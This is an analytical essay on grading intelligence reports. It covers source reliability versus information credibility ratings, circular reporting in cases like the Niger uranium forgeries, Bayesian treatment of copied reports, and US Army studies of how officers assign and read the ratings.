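A defender of the scale could cite the same history. Since October 1946, dozens of reports had warned of a North Korean attack, and by late 1949 such talk was almost routine. The troop movements in the spring of 1950 resembled a rotation of units that had taken place every year since 1947. The agent's report of 10 March moved the date of the attack from March or April to June. Nobody could have told from the report alone whether the attack had really been postponed or the new date was an excuse for a prediction that was about to fail.

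A grader should therefore consider how plausible a claim was beforehand. Under Samet's definition, the credibility number reflects all other available information, including a ship's habits. If the *Marisol* has left on a Sunday 99 times out of 100, a grader should want better support for a Friday departure than for a Sunday one. How much better also depends on how often such reports are wrong.

This reply justifies caution in March 1950, but it is less convincing for June. A report that reached Washington on 19 June described extensive troop movements along the border, tanks massing near it and large deliveries of weapons. North Korea had also moved all civilians out of a strip two kilometres deep and restricted freight on the route from Wonsan to Ch'orwon to military supplies. Nobody drew a conclusion from this. The yearly rotation could explain troop movements, but it is hard to see why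 it would require moving civilians out. On the same day, Willoughby reported that Soviet advisers apparently thought the time was right to subdue South Korea by political means.

Strong evidence should be able to overcome a strong expectation. The grader can allow for this by asking how well a report fits the possibility that something has changed, as well as how well it fits the old pattern. Tank movements near a border fit both a rotation and an invasion, so they do little to show which is coming, but an empty border strip fits an invasion much better than a rotation.

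The expectation also needs evidence. Two years of Sunday sailings are a good reason to doubt a report of a Friday sailing, but an institution's general opinion of foreigners is not. Schnabel lists distrust of Asian agents and a belief that the South Koreans tended to cry wolf among the reasons for the failure in June. According to a CIA article on intelligence mistakes in Korea, a low opinion of Chinese soldiers became accepted in the Far East Command. A grader who marks down a report for such reasons also lets an opinion of the source affect the credibility number, which the independence rule forbids.

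### Keeping a surprising report alive

A grader who has to give a surprising report a 4 can explain the grade in a remark. For the Friday sailing, it might read: "Conflicts with two years of Sunday departures. No other report on this sailing. New owners since last month may have changed the timetable. Check whether she takes on fuel by Thursday." The reader learns that the ship's habits are the only evidence against the report, and how to test the report before Friday. If she takes on fuel, the grader can revise the number.

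The remark should also separate what the informant saw from what he concluded. The 2003 NATO agreement, as Icard quotes it, requires intelligence reports to distinguish clearly between fact and interpretation. If the informant saw crates of food going aboard and inferred a Friday departure, the food may deserve a 2 even if the date deserves a 4. A U.S. State Department telegram of 1 November 1950 about Chinese soldiers in Korea made this distinction. It reported 18 prisoners from one corps area and used "appears" for the inference that the Chinese units in the northwest consisted of one battalion from each of six divisions, so a reader who doubted the inference could still use the prisoner count.

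A low number need not determine where staff file the report. USAIC&FH's *Processing of All Source Intelligence* (1995), a handout from the US Army's intelligence school, separates credibility from pertinence, which is whether anyone needs the information now or might need it later. Staff keep information of possible future value in a cross-indexed reference file. They also keep a permanent journal of messages received, but delete obsolete entries from their workbook. If they put the Friday report in the reference file under the ship's name, they can match a second report of a Friday sailing to it.

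After the invasion of South Korea, Major General Lyman Lemnitzer, who had faced sharp questions in Congress about the failure to foresee it, recommended a standing procedure for warnings of attack. Any intelligence agency that believed an attack was impending would tell the officials concerned promptly and in person, so that the warning would not lie "buried in a series of routine CIA intelligence reports". His proposal applied only when an agency already believed the warning, so it would not have covered the agent's report of 10 March, which Willoughby's command did not believe. For a report like that, the grader could add a line on what would follow if it were true, so that a commander can decide whether even a small chance of an invasion is worth checking.

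## Checking whether confirming reports are independent

Before giving the *Marisol* report a 1, the grader has to find out where the confirming report came from. Circular reporting occurs when one claim arrives by several routes and staff mistake it for several independent reports.

### How one claim becomes several

Suppose the clerk in the harbour office tells the informant that the ship will sail on Friday. That evening he tells a barman, who works for an allied intelligence service. A local journalist overhears the conversation and prints a line about the sailing. By Wednesday headquarters has the informant's report, a report from the ally and a press cutting from the embassy. All three give Friday as the sailing date, but only the clerk has seen the sailing order.

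The clerk is a shared sub-source, a person who supplies information to sources without dealing with either agency. Sub-sources are easy to miss because a report usually describes only the last person in the chain. The Independent gave two examples from Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq. One "main source" of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, had passed on what he heard in his own circle. Another had relayed a report from a sub-source. An analyst who counted main sources would not have known how many people had seen anything for themselves.

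Liaison services, foreign agencies that share intelligence, make it harder to trace a report to its source. If the ally sends the barman's report to two other countries, each may forward its own summary to headquarters without naming a source. Two agencies may also be paying the same man under different code names, and neither will want to tell the other who he is.

A single source who reports often can have a similar effect. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons facilities from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He was a fabricator, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a US presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. The commission also criticised the short articles the president receives each morning, because daily articles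 on one topic seem to confirm each other even when they all come from the same source.

If the grader doesn't notice that both reports come from the clerk, the informant's report gets a 1, although no second source has confirmed it. The mistake can also affect the reliability letters. The informant's officer may record the ally's report as confirmation that the informant was right, and the ally may use the informant's report to confirm the barman's, so that one remark by the clerk improves both men's records.

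### What a copied report is worth

Suppose that before any report arrives, headquarters puts the probability of a Friday sailing at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Each source says "Friday" 80% of the time if the ship will sail then, and 20% of the time if it won't. A "Friday" report is therefore 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as probable if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. This number is the report's likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

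The first report raises the odds from 1/4 to 1, or a probability of 0.50. A second independent report raises them to 4, or 0.80. The reports are independent if, whether or not the ship will sail on Friday, what the first source said doesn't change what the second is likely to say. A copy isn't independent because it repeats "Friday" either way. Its likelihood ratio is 1/1 = 1, so the probability stays at 0.50.

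Often the grader can't tell whether the second report is a copy. If the chance that it is a copy is 0.5, the probability of seeing the second report is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 when it is false. The ratio falls to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the final probability is 0.60.

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Its likelihood ratio | Probability of a Friday sailing |
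|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 |

With an even chance of copying, the answer is below 0.65, the midpoint between 0.50 and 0.80, because the agreement is itself a sign of copying. A copy always agrees with the first report, while an independent source would agree only half the time in this example, so the agreement raises the chance that the second report is a copy from 1/2 to 2/3.

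More copies make the error worse. A reader who treats five copies of one report as five independent reports will calculate a probability of 0.996, when the correct probability is still 0.50.

Reports from sources who share a sub-source may not be exact copies, since each source can garble what he heard. Suppose the clerk has the 80% and 20% rates above, and each man who hears from him passes on his answer correctly 90% of the time. One such report gives a probability of 0.42, and a second that agrees gives 0.49. The second report helps slightly because the first man is less likely to have misheard if another man reports the same answer. But no matter how many of these men report, the probability cannot rise above 0.50, which is what it would be if headquarters had heard from the clerk directly.

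### Whether people allow for copies

In *Any consensus will do* (2018), the Yale psychologists Yousif, Aboody and Keil asked whether people consider why sources agree or only notice that they do. They distinguished a true consensus, in which the sources draw on independent primary sources, from a false one, in which they all rely on a single primary source. In four experiments they published the following year, participants were equally confident in conclusions drawn from either kind, even immediately after saying that a true consensus was more believable.

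Some extra confidence in a repeated claim can be reasonable. If four people each examined a document before relying on it, their agreement is some evidence that it isn't an obvious fake. But that doesn't explain why participants gave independent sources no extra weight right after saying they were more believable. The experiments did not test trained graders, who may do better. Still, the results suggest that graders need a procedure for checking independence, not just a reminder about it.

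### The Niger uranium reports

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, several governments appeared to have evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The CIA distributed reports on 15 October 2001, 5 February 2002 and 25 March 2002, all based on information from the same foreign government service. The second included what the CIA called the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons of uranium a year. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* describes the service as widely reported to be Italian. The CIA did not name the service in the reports and did not know how the service had obtained the information.

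CIA analysts were careful at first, writing in a brief of 18 October 2001 that no other source corroborated the deal. More support arrived over the following year, but most of it proved much weaker than it seemed.

| Apparent support | What lay behind it |
|---|---|
| The CIA's three reports, October 2001 to March 2002 | Forged documents, by way of one foreign service |
| A French official's statement in November 2002 that Iraq had tried to buy uranium | The same documents, as the US government learned in March 2003 |
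| A report on a former US ambassador's trip to Niger, March 2002 | Separate sources, but no evidence of a sale |
| A US Navy report of uranium in a warehouse in Benin, November 2002 | An officer who visited saw only what looked like cotton bales, though he had no radiation detector |
| The British government's claim, September 2002 | Disputed |

A confirming report must support the same claim as well as have a different origin, as Joseph Wilson's trip to Niger shows. Wilson, a former ambassador to Gabon who knew Niger, went for the CIA in February 2002. A former prime minister of Niger told him that he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state. But the former prime minister also recalled that in June 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium.

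Analysts drew opposite conclusions from this. According to *Niger Conclusions*, part of the US Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report, most thought it made the original reports more credible, while the State Department's analysts thought it supported their view that Niger was unlikely to sell. The former prime minister's account was some evidence that Iraq had been interested in 1999, but it could not confirm that the two countries had signed an agreement in July 2000.

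An Italian journalist gave copies of the documents themselves to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. A State Department analyst soon became suspicious of them. CIA analysts did not ask for copies until January 2003, partly because they believed they already had the text. On 28 January President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa.

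The United States gave the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 4 February, and the agency's inspectors quickly identified them as forgeries. The CIA agreed, concluded that its three original reports came from the forged documents, and recalled all three in early April. The commission called the failure to examine the documents earlier "a major failure of the intelligence system". The Senate committee thought that before October 2002 analysts could reasonably suspect that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. But it found that the claim in the official estimate published that month, that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to procure uranium, overstated what the agencies knew.

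The French position is less clear than the table suggests. In the Los Angeles Times' *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence*, a French government official recalled that his country's experts thought the British claim was "totally crazy" because nothing backed it up. The foreign ministry and the experts may have disagreed. On either account, France provided no independent confirmation.

### The unresolved British claim

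Butler's committee concluded that Britain had intelligence from "several different sources" that Iraqi officials visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium, according to excerpts in the Los Angeles Times (2004). The committee considered this intelligence credible, but not conclusive evidence that Iraq bought uranium. It also said that the British government did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment.

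That last point is weaker than it looks, because the CIA did not have the documents either when it issued its three reports, yet all three were based on their contents. Britain could have received a summary in the same way.

Talking Points Memo, an American political website, argued that MI6's first source was a summary of the forged documents. It inferred this from an earlier British inquiry, which reported that MI6 had two sources and that the forgeries did not change MI6's judgement of the second. The inference is plausible, but it does not discredit the second source, and the inquiry found it reasonable for MI6 to keep relying on that source.

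Others were less satisfied. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Decision to go to War in Iraq* (2003) called it "very odd indeed" that the government denied relying on the forged evidence but was still reviewing its other evidence eight months later. *The Butler Review*, a page on the website of the British MP Lynne Jones, objects that parliamentary answers referred to only one source, from a third country. An IAEA spokesman said in May 2004 that the agency had received nothing that appeared to be based on anything other than the forged documents, though the agency could judge only what governments chose to show it.

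The inquiries therefore established that the American reports and the initial French assessment shared an origin, but not that all the British evidence did. An outside grader who doesn't know who the second British source was can't be certain that he was separate, so should not give the claim a 1.

### Tracing a report to its origin

First, the grader should trace each report back to whoever first saw or read what it describes. For the port reports, this means going past the informant and the barman to the clerk. If the trail ends at a document, the grader should ask for a copy, because a summary leaves out the physical evidence. The State Department analyst became suspicious of the Niger papers partly because of a stamp, which the CIA's "verbatim text" could not have shown him. The same stamp appeared on an accompanying paper about a military campaign that would have united Iraq and Iran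 against the major world powers, which he found completely implausible.

The grader also has to decide which errors a second source can rule out. An intercepted message from the shipping line would show that the clerk had not misread the sailing order. But if the line had issued a false order to mislead anyone watching, the clerk and the intercept would both be wrong for the same reason. A photograph of the crew casting off on Friday would not depend on the order, though it would come too late to help the patrol ship.

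Next, the grader compares wording, errors and dates. Shared mistakes are especially useful. Two sources may agree on a correct detail because both know the truth, but if both had accurate information, they would have no reason to make the same odd mistake. One of the CIA's three reports described 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday, when it was a Friday, and the forged documents contained the same mistake.

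Finding no shared errors proves much less, because any summary or translation can remove them. The State Department's translation of the Niger documents removed some signs of forgery. Dates can rule out one direction of copying but not a common origin. If the informant reported on Tuesday and the newspaper printed its story on Wednesday, he did not get the date from the paper, but both may have got it from the clerk.

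The third check is to ask the collector about sub-sources. The officer handling the informant can ask who told him about the sailing and who else that person told. The second question might lead to the barman. The CIA tried something similar on 3 February 2003, when it asked a foreign service whether its information on a 1999 Niger deal had come from another country's service. The service replied that the information was of "national origin" and that it had no copy of the contract. The CIA asked the right question, but it had only the service's word for the answer.

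Sometimes the collector doesn't know enough to say where a report originated. The foreign service that handled Curveball refused to let the Americans meet him, and the DIA passed on his reports without properly vetting him. In such a case, the grader should record the origin as unknown and allow for the chance that the report repeats another one.

Last, the grader records the lineage of each report, meaning its first observer, the people who passed it on and how anyone established this. For the port, the record might look like this:

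| Report | Route | Origin | How the grader knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informant's report | Clerk to informant | Clerk | The informant named him |
| Ally's report | Clerk to barman to allied service | Clerk | The ally confirmed it |
| Newspaper story | Unknown | Unknown | The journalist would not say |

Headquarters then has three reports, with one known origin and one unknown. If the clerk later proves to be a liar, staff can also use the record to find and correct every report that depends on him. Without such a system, bad reports stay in use. The commission found that information from another source, whom the DIA already knew to be a fabricator, reached the October 2002 estimate. The same information appeared in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, almost a year after officials had discredited the man. US agencies then had no uniform rule requiring them to recall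 or reissue such reports.

### Protecting the source

The lineage record could expose sources if it leaked. If only one clerk in the harbour office sees sailing orders, even "a clerk with access to sailing orders" could identify him. Liaison services also worry about exposing their sources, and may stop sharing if a partner circulates too much about them. Agencies therefore limit what they tell readers, which makes it harder to recognise when one report repeats another.

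One method is to describe a source's access and record without identifying him. The CIA called Wilson "a contact with excellent access who does not have an established reporting record". It also warned that the people he spoke to knew their remarks could reach the US government and might have wanted to influence it. A reader could learn a good deal from this about motive and distance from the events. But if another agency had also spoken to Wilson and described him differently, the reader could not have known that both descriptions were of the same man.

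Another method is to give a fuller version of a report to fewer people. In February 2002 the CIA sent Vice President Cheney an assessment that named the foreign service behind the Niger reports, while other readers got a version that did not name it. This protects the service, but the analysts best able to notice that reports share an origin may see only the shorter version.

Secrecy also affected what the public heard. For Bush's January 2003 speech, a CIA official and a White House official agreed to cite the already public British claim rather than classified American intelligence. Anyone who had heard earlier American statements about the uranium could easily have taken the British claim as confirmation by a second government, whether or not it had a separate origin.

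After the invasion, CIA director George Tenet decided that the agency's analysts should learn more about sources. The New York Times reported that the CIA still accepted its duty to protect sources, but that Tenet's decision did not bind the 14 other agencies he oversaw. These included the DIA, which had distributed reports from an inadequately identified defector.

As a more limited solution, a small office that knows the real identities could give each origin a random code. If the informant's report and the ally's both carried the code 417, a reader could see that they came from one person without learning that he was a clerk. The match would still tell readers that two services depend on the same person, so the office might have to restrict the codes as well. It would also need the ally's cooperation. If the ally refused to say where the barman got his information, the grader could still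 give the Friday report a 2 and add "second report may share an origin".

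## Whether graders keep the two ratings apart

The independence rule requires a grader to judge the port informant and his report separately. The best field evidence on whether graders do this comes from *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968), in which Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the ratings that US Army units gave reports during a field exercise. The study was also meant to address the Army's concern about how often people left ratings out, since the Army was developing a computer system for battlefield information that rejected any intelligence report without both.

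### Ratings from a field exercise

*Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* (Ringel, Baker and colleagues, 1969) describes a study of every message that two divisions of one corps filed over seven days. About 70% of the messages for the intelligence staff were spot reports, short accounts of something seen in the field. Nearly all of them came from troops in contact with the enemy or from long-range patrols.

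Fewer than half of the reports carried both ratings, according to Samet. People who wrote on plain paper instead of a standard form left the ratings out. Some of those who did rate their reports may therefore have been just completing the form, without judging the source or the information.

Icard gives the most detailed breakdown of the ratings. The researchers collected 716 joint ratings and could use 695 of them. On a grid with the letters down the side and the numbers across the top, a report lies on the diagonal if its letter and number have the same position on their scales.

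| Joint rating | Reports | Share of 695 |
|---|---|---|
| On the diagonal (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6) | 608 | 87% |
| B2 alone | 518 | 75% |
| Letter better than number, such as B3 | 75 | 11% |
| Number better than letter, such as B1 | 12 | 2% |

The 518 reports rated B2 make up 72% of all 716 ratings and 74.5% of the 695 usable ones. Samet gives the second figure as 74% and Icard gives it as 75%.

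### Why the letter was usually better than the number

When the letter and number differed, the letter was better in 75 cases and the number in 12, so graders tended to rate sources more highly than reports. Icard reads this as a slight sign that officers gave more weight to credibility than to reliability, but the joint ratings can't show which mattered more. To find that out, a researcher would also need a separate judgement from the graders, such as how far they would rely on the report overall, and would then check which rating it followed more closely.

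A simpler explanation is that, under the definitions, a patrol could earn an A from its past work alone, but its report needed confirmation to earn a 1. An excellent patrol's first sighting of a column of tanks should therefore have received an A2, even if nobody doubted the report. Graders may also have been reluctant to call fellow soldiers unreliable but willing to give one of their reports a 3.

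The definitions may also account for the 12 opposite cases. Icard says that 21 of the 36 possible codes never appeared, but he lists 22. If the list is right, all 12 cases were B1, which is the correct rating when another source confirms a report from a usually reliable patrol. If the list is right, somebody also used E6. Any E6 reports would be among the 75 with a "better" letter, but they don't belong there, because a 6 means the grader cannot judge the report.

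### How a diagonal pattern can arise

Some of the matches in the 87% would have occurred by coincidence, so the figure alone does not show that graders confused the two ratings. At least 518 of the 695 reports (74.5%) had a B, and at least 518 had a 2. If the letters and numbers had been unconnected, at least 0.745 × 0.745 = 56% of the reports would still have been B2, and between 56% and 69% would have been on the diagonal, depending on how the remaining letters and numbers were distributed. The actual figure of 87% is well above that range, so the two ratings were linked, but much more weakly than a comparison with an evenly filled grid would suggest.

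Much of this link could arise because reliable sources send more true reports. Suppose that 90% of reports come from B sources, who are right 90% of the time, and the other 10% come from D sources, who are right 30% of the time. A grader who never sees the letters gives a 2 to 90% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones, and a 4 to the rest. The B sources then get a 2 for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83% of their reports, and the D sources get a 4 for 59% of theirs. Overall, 75% of the reports are B2 and 6% are D4, so 81% are on the diagonal.

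This invented grader's ratings come close to the Army's figures without breaking the rule. But real graders are probably worse at telling true reports from false ones, so the link between good sources and true reports would explain less of the pattern.

The exercise probably also reduced the number of mismatched ratings. Ringel and colleagues note that scenarios for such exercises rarely included ambiguous information, deliberate deception or information with no history behind it. Graders never used B5 or B6, but the exercise may have given them few chances to do so.

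The ratings also show very little about how graders treat bad sources. Samet reports that A1 and B2 together made up 80% of the total, which leaves about 50 reports for C3, D4, E5 and F6 combined. No grader used E1, but the exercise had so few E sources that this could easily be because no other source confirmed any of their reports.

### The confirmed reports

The reports graded 1 provide better evidence that one rating affected the other. Samet's percentages imply that about 40 reports were graded A1. At most 75 other reports could have had an A, so graders treated at least about a third of the reports from A sources as confirmed. They did so for at most 12 of the 530 reports from B sources, or about 2%.

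It is hard to see why confirmation should depend so heavily on the source's record. A second patrol can see the same tanks whether the first patrol is rated A or B. True reports are easier to confirm, and A sources send more of them, but B sources are also right most of the time. The difference in accuracy is far too small to explain a gap of more than ten to one.

One possible explanation is that graders more readily called a report confirmed when they already trusted the source. Another is that they gave the source a better letter because someone had confirmed this particular report. Either would break the rule that the two ratings be independent.

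The two ratings may also match for reasons other than graders letting one influence the other. If several patrols watch the same road, their reports will often confirm one another, and over time that record could lead graders to rate each patrol A. Or one unit may have written A1 on nearly everything while the others wrote B2, so that the figures reflect local habits more than judgements about particular reports. A breakdown by grader would show whether this second explanation applies.

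### What happened in the classroom

In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace had officers on an intelligence course rate reports, then compared their ratings with the instructors' answers. According to Samet, the officers differed from the instructors about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% of the time on credibility. Icard attributes these figures to the 1968 study, but Samet is probably the more reliable source, having written for the Army institute that was preparing the follow-up for publication. The two error rates imply that the officers matched the instructors on both ratings between 36% and 51% of the time.

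The credibility number was probably harder because it combines several questions whose answers can conflict. Ringel and colleagues call it a "complex multidimensional scale", whereas they see the letter as measuring only one thing. The border between a 4 and a 6 is also unclear, so the instructors' answer may not have been the only defensible one.

The 49% does not show that the letter influenced the number. Suppose the correct rating for a report was D2. D4 and D1 would both count as wrong, but only an officer who wrote D4 could have marked the report down because of its source. To find out whether reliability affected the credibility ratings, one would have to check whether the wrong numbers tended to be closer than the correct ones to the letter's position on its scale.

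Officers who used a decision flow chart were no faster or more accurate than those who worked without one. Ringel and colleagues describe what appears to be the same trial, with two versions of the chart. Each was a series of yes-or-no questions leading to a rating. One followed the Army's field manual, and the other included suggestions from teachers at the Army's intelligence school in Oberammergau, Germany.

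The researchers concluded that a division's intelligence officer had no time for such an elaborate rating scheme, even with every step laid out. This conclusion is less certain than the finding that the charts failed, because it is based partly on conversations with the teachers and questionnaires from students. The manual's wording may also have been part of the problem, because graders had to judge whether a report was "confirmed" without a definition of how much confirmation was enough.

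### Whether people make one judgement or two

If graders judge the source and the report separately, this should be visible in how they rate a varied set of reports on many scales. Miron, Patten and Halpin tried this in *The Structure of Combat Intelligence Ratings* (1978). According to the U.S. Army Research Institute's *Abstracts of ARI Research Publications, FY 1978* (1980), 21 trained and 34 untrained Army intelligence personnel each rated 40 reports on 50 scales, including the two standard ones. The researchers then analysed how the ratings were related.

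In one study, participants did not distinguish between reliability and credibility. Their ratings instead reflected three broader judgements, which the researchers tentatively called accuracy, relevance and directness.

This is almost certainly the study that Icard cites as an experiment with 55 officers and 40 messages, since the numbers of people and reports match and he gives the same three factors. He describes the participants as officers on an intelligence course, but according to the institute's abstract, most of them were untrained.

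According to Icard, credibility accounted for 57% of the quality of the messages, relevance for 19% and directness for 6%. He takes this as further evidence that credibility dominates reliability. But if the participants did not separate the two, the factor called accuracy probably contains both. The 57% would then measure a general impression of whether to believe the report, and could not be used to tell whether the source or the content contributed more.

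The result also depends on which 40 reports the participants saw. If the sources with good records had mostly sent plausible reports, even a perfect grader's two ratings would have been correlated. A fair test needs plenty of mismatched cases, such as an implausible claim from an excellent source or a well-supported one from a known liar.

In a second study that year, Halpin, Moses and Johnson used two new sets of 40 messages. One group of 28 captains rated messages from the Battle of the Bulge, the German offensive of December 1944, and another 28 rated messages from an imaginary conflict. In both groups, the main factors were truth and a combination of relevance, importance and threat. Source reliability was again not a separate main factor.

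The second study makes it less likely that the first result came from one unusual set of reports. Together, the two studies are the best evidence that people tend to form one opinion about whether to believe a report and then express it in both ratings. They don't show how often this happens when a grader has a real file on the source and real reports to compare.

### Data that would separate the explanations

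The simplest test would vary only the informant's record. Researchers could give 100 graders the same report that the *Marisol* will sail on Friday and the same file on the ship. Half would read that the informant had been right in nine of his last ten reports, and half that he had been right in three. The two groups should give different letters for reliability, but under the 2003 NATO definitions their numbers for credibility should not differ. If the first group gave better numbers on average, the informant's record must have affected them.

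A second trial would keep the informant's record the same and give only half the graders an intercept that supports the Friday date. The numbers should then differ between the two groups, but the letters should stay the same. It would also help to have one person assign the letters and another the numbers on a large batch of real reports, without seeing each other's work. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

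| Explanation for matching ratings | Better record, same evidence | Same record, better evidence | Separate graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources send more true reports | Only the letter improves | Only the number improves | The match remains |
| The letter influences the number | Both improve | Only the number improves | The match weakens |
| Graders record one overall impression twice | Both improve | Both improve | The match weakens |
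| Graders write B2 out of habit | Neither changes | Neither changes | The match remains |

Several of these explanations may be true at once. A grader might write B2 on routine reports and think carefully about surprising ones, so the trials should include both. Asking people how they expect the two ratings to relate is less useful than running trials. About three-quarters of Samet's captains treated the ratings as strongly related, but a grader can expect reliable sources to send credible reports and still rate the source and the report separately.

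Agencies could also check reports they have already graded, if they know which ones proved true. Among reports graded B, those rated 2 should have proved true more often than those rated 4. If there was no such difference, the numbers gave readers no information beyond the letter. A difference would mean that the numbers added some information, although the letter might still have influenced them.

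This would need a large archive, because there may be few ratings other than B2. In the 1968 data, at most 87 reports rated B had a number other than 2. An exercise would make checking easier, since the organisers know where the opposing units were. But in his 2024 review of the evidence, Icard still relied on the 1968 exercise for ratings from the field.

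## How consistently readers interpret the ratings

A reader at headquarters who receives the *Marisol* report graded B2 still has to decide how likely a Friday sailing is. Different readers may interpret the same B2 differently, and so may one reader on different days. The most detailed early evidence on both problems comes from Samet's experiment with 37 US Army captains, the same officers who had trouble recalling the labels.

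### Samet's six tasks

About 60 officers attended each of two sessions two weeks apart, and 49 attended both. Samet excluded 12 of the 49 because some of their answers were incoherent, so the remaining 37 were probably more consistent than officers in general. Of the 37, 21 had used the ratings for between six months and four years before their intelligence course, and 16 had never used them.

| Form | Task | Session |
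|---|---|---|
| 1 | Say how adequate the ratings are for the Army's needs | Start of the first, end of the second |
| 2 | Fill in missing words from the labels | First |
| 3 | Choose the more likely of two rated reports, 100 times | Both |
| 4 | Guess one rating from the other | Both |
| 5 | Give a probability for each joint rating from A1 to E5 | Both |
| 6 | Give a probability for each letter alone and each number alone | Both |

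The officers reread the field manual's section on the ratings before Form 3 and could consult it while completing the last four forms, so forgetting the labels can't explain much of the disagreement in their answers.

### Whether a letter suggests a number

In Form 4, the officers imagined a faulty computer that delivered each report's letter rating but lost its number rating. They estimated the chance of each possible number. In a second part, they saw the number and estimated the chance of each letter.

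Ten of the 37 officers gave every number the same chance, one in six, whatever the letter. Samet counted them as treating the two ratings as independent, in line with the manual. But independence requires only that the letter not affect the chance of each number. Some numbers can still be more common than others, as in the Army's field exercise, where about three-quarters of the joint ratings were B2. These ten officers may have mistaken an instruction to graders for a prediction about which ratings would occur.

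The other 27 expected the ratings to match. Given a C, they thought a 3 was most likely, and they gave lower chances to numbers further from 3. This is reasonable, because reliable sources send more true reports. But none of the 27 gave chances that added up to 100% across the six numbers. Samet had not asked them to, but the totals suggest that they were recording a general sense of likelihood rather than estimating how often each number would occur.

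In a closing questionnaire, 24 of the 37 officers said they could not truly judge reliability and credibility independently when rating a single report. The officers split 18 to 19 on whether the letter or the number was easier to assign. In Baker and Mace's classroom study, however, officers differed from their instructors about three times as often on the number as on the letter.

### How much the number outweighed the letter

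In Form 3, the officers knew that the enemy would attack one of two camps. One report, rated A3 for example, named camp X, and the other, rated C1 for example, named camp Y. Samet told the officers to assume that the ratings were correct and asked which attack was more likely.

In each of the 100 pairs, one rating had the better letter and the other had the better number. The pairs covered every such combination from A1 to E5, so an officer who gave the two scales equal weight would have favoured the rating with the better number about half the time. On average, the officers favoured it in 72% of pairs in the first session and 78% in the second. Their preferences were fairly stable between sessions (correlation 0.74), and only one officer favoured the better letter in most pairs both times.

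Form 5 asked for probabilities instead of choices. The officers imagined a report that the enemy would attack their own camp the next day, and estimated how likely the attack was under each joint rating. These are the averages over both sessions:

| Information credibility | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
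| 3 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Changing the letter from A to E lowered the probability by 0.28 on average, while changing the number from 1 to 5 lowered it by 0.61. Two steps on the letter scale had about the same effect as one step on the number scale. E1 scored 0.75 and A3 scored 0.74, so a number two steps better made up for the worst possible letter. An officer who used this table to answer Form 3 would have followed the number in about 80 of the 100 pairs, close to what the officers actually did.

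The answers to Form 6, which asked about each rating alone, show the same imbalance. A report with an E and no number got an average probability of 0.18, and one with a 1 and no letter got 0.93. A report with both got 0.75, much closer to the average for the 1 alone.

Samet also tested how well each officer's answers for single ratings predicted his answers for joint ratings. The number had more influence than the letter for 33 of the 37 officers, less for two, and the same for two. In the questionnaire, 35 officers said they would rather know the number than the letter if they could have only one.

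Samet was not surprised, because a reader usually cares about the source only as a guide to whether the report is true. The old label for a 1, "Confirmed by other sources", may also have contributed, since an officer who saw E1 could reason that someone other than the unreliable source had supported the claim.

The letter mattered most for reports graded 3, where going from A to E lowered the probability by 0.34, and least for reports graded 1, where the drop was 0.21. A careful reader would also rely more on the source's record when the other evidence is inconclusive. But part of the difference may be due to the probability scale, which leaves less room for change near 0 or 1.

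### Agreement on order but not on probability

The officers largely agreed on which joint ratings were better than others. Samet found an average correlation of 0.89 between any two officers' rankings of the 25 joint ratings. He also describes an earlier study by Meeland and Rhyne (1967), which found that collectors, analysts and users of intelligence agreed closely on how much confidence the ratings deserved relative to one another. If headquarters only has to decide which of two reports to read first, most readers will probably make the same choice.

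They agreed much less on how likely a report was to be true. For "fairly reliable" alone, the officers' probabilities ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and the range for "possibly true" was the same. Suppose a commander wants to move the patrol ship if a Friday sailing is at least 60% likely. One officer would keep the ship in port after reading a report graded C ("fairly reliable"), and another would send it out. They wouldn't discover why they disagreed if they discussed the source only as "fairly reliable".

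Some answers seemed inconsistent with the label. One officer gave a report from a D source, "not usually reliable", a probability of 0.70. The officers generally disagreed more about poor ratings than good ones. Among joint ratings, they agreed most on A1, with every answer between 0.88 and 1.00, and least on E1, which combines a poor rating for the source with the best rating for the information.

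An officer's answers to different tasks could also conflict. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, describe how Samet compared officers' choices between reports with the probabilities they gave. An officer who chose a C1 report over an A3 report should also give C1 the higher probability. In about a third of cases, officers instead gave the rating they had rejected a higher probability or gave both ratings the same one. Equal probabilities are not a contradiction, since the first task forced a choice, but the great majority of officers contradicted themselves at least some of the time.

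The officers' opinion of the scales fell after they had done the tasks and seen a summary of the group's answers. Their average rating of the scales dropped from 1.18 to 0.46, on a range from −3 ("very inadequate") to +3 ("very adequate"). Most of them still thought the problem was how officers used the ratings, not the scales themselves. Samet thought the scales were at fault, and the spread of answers for "fairly reliable" supports him, because the officers had the manual's explanation in front of them when they answered.

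### Where the labels turn negative

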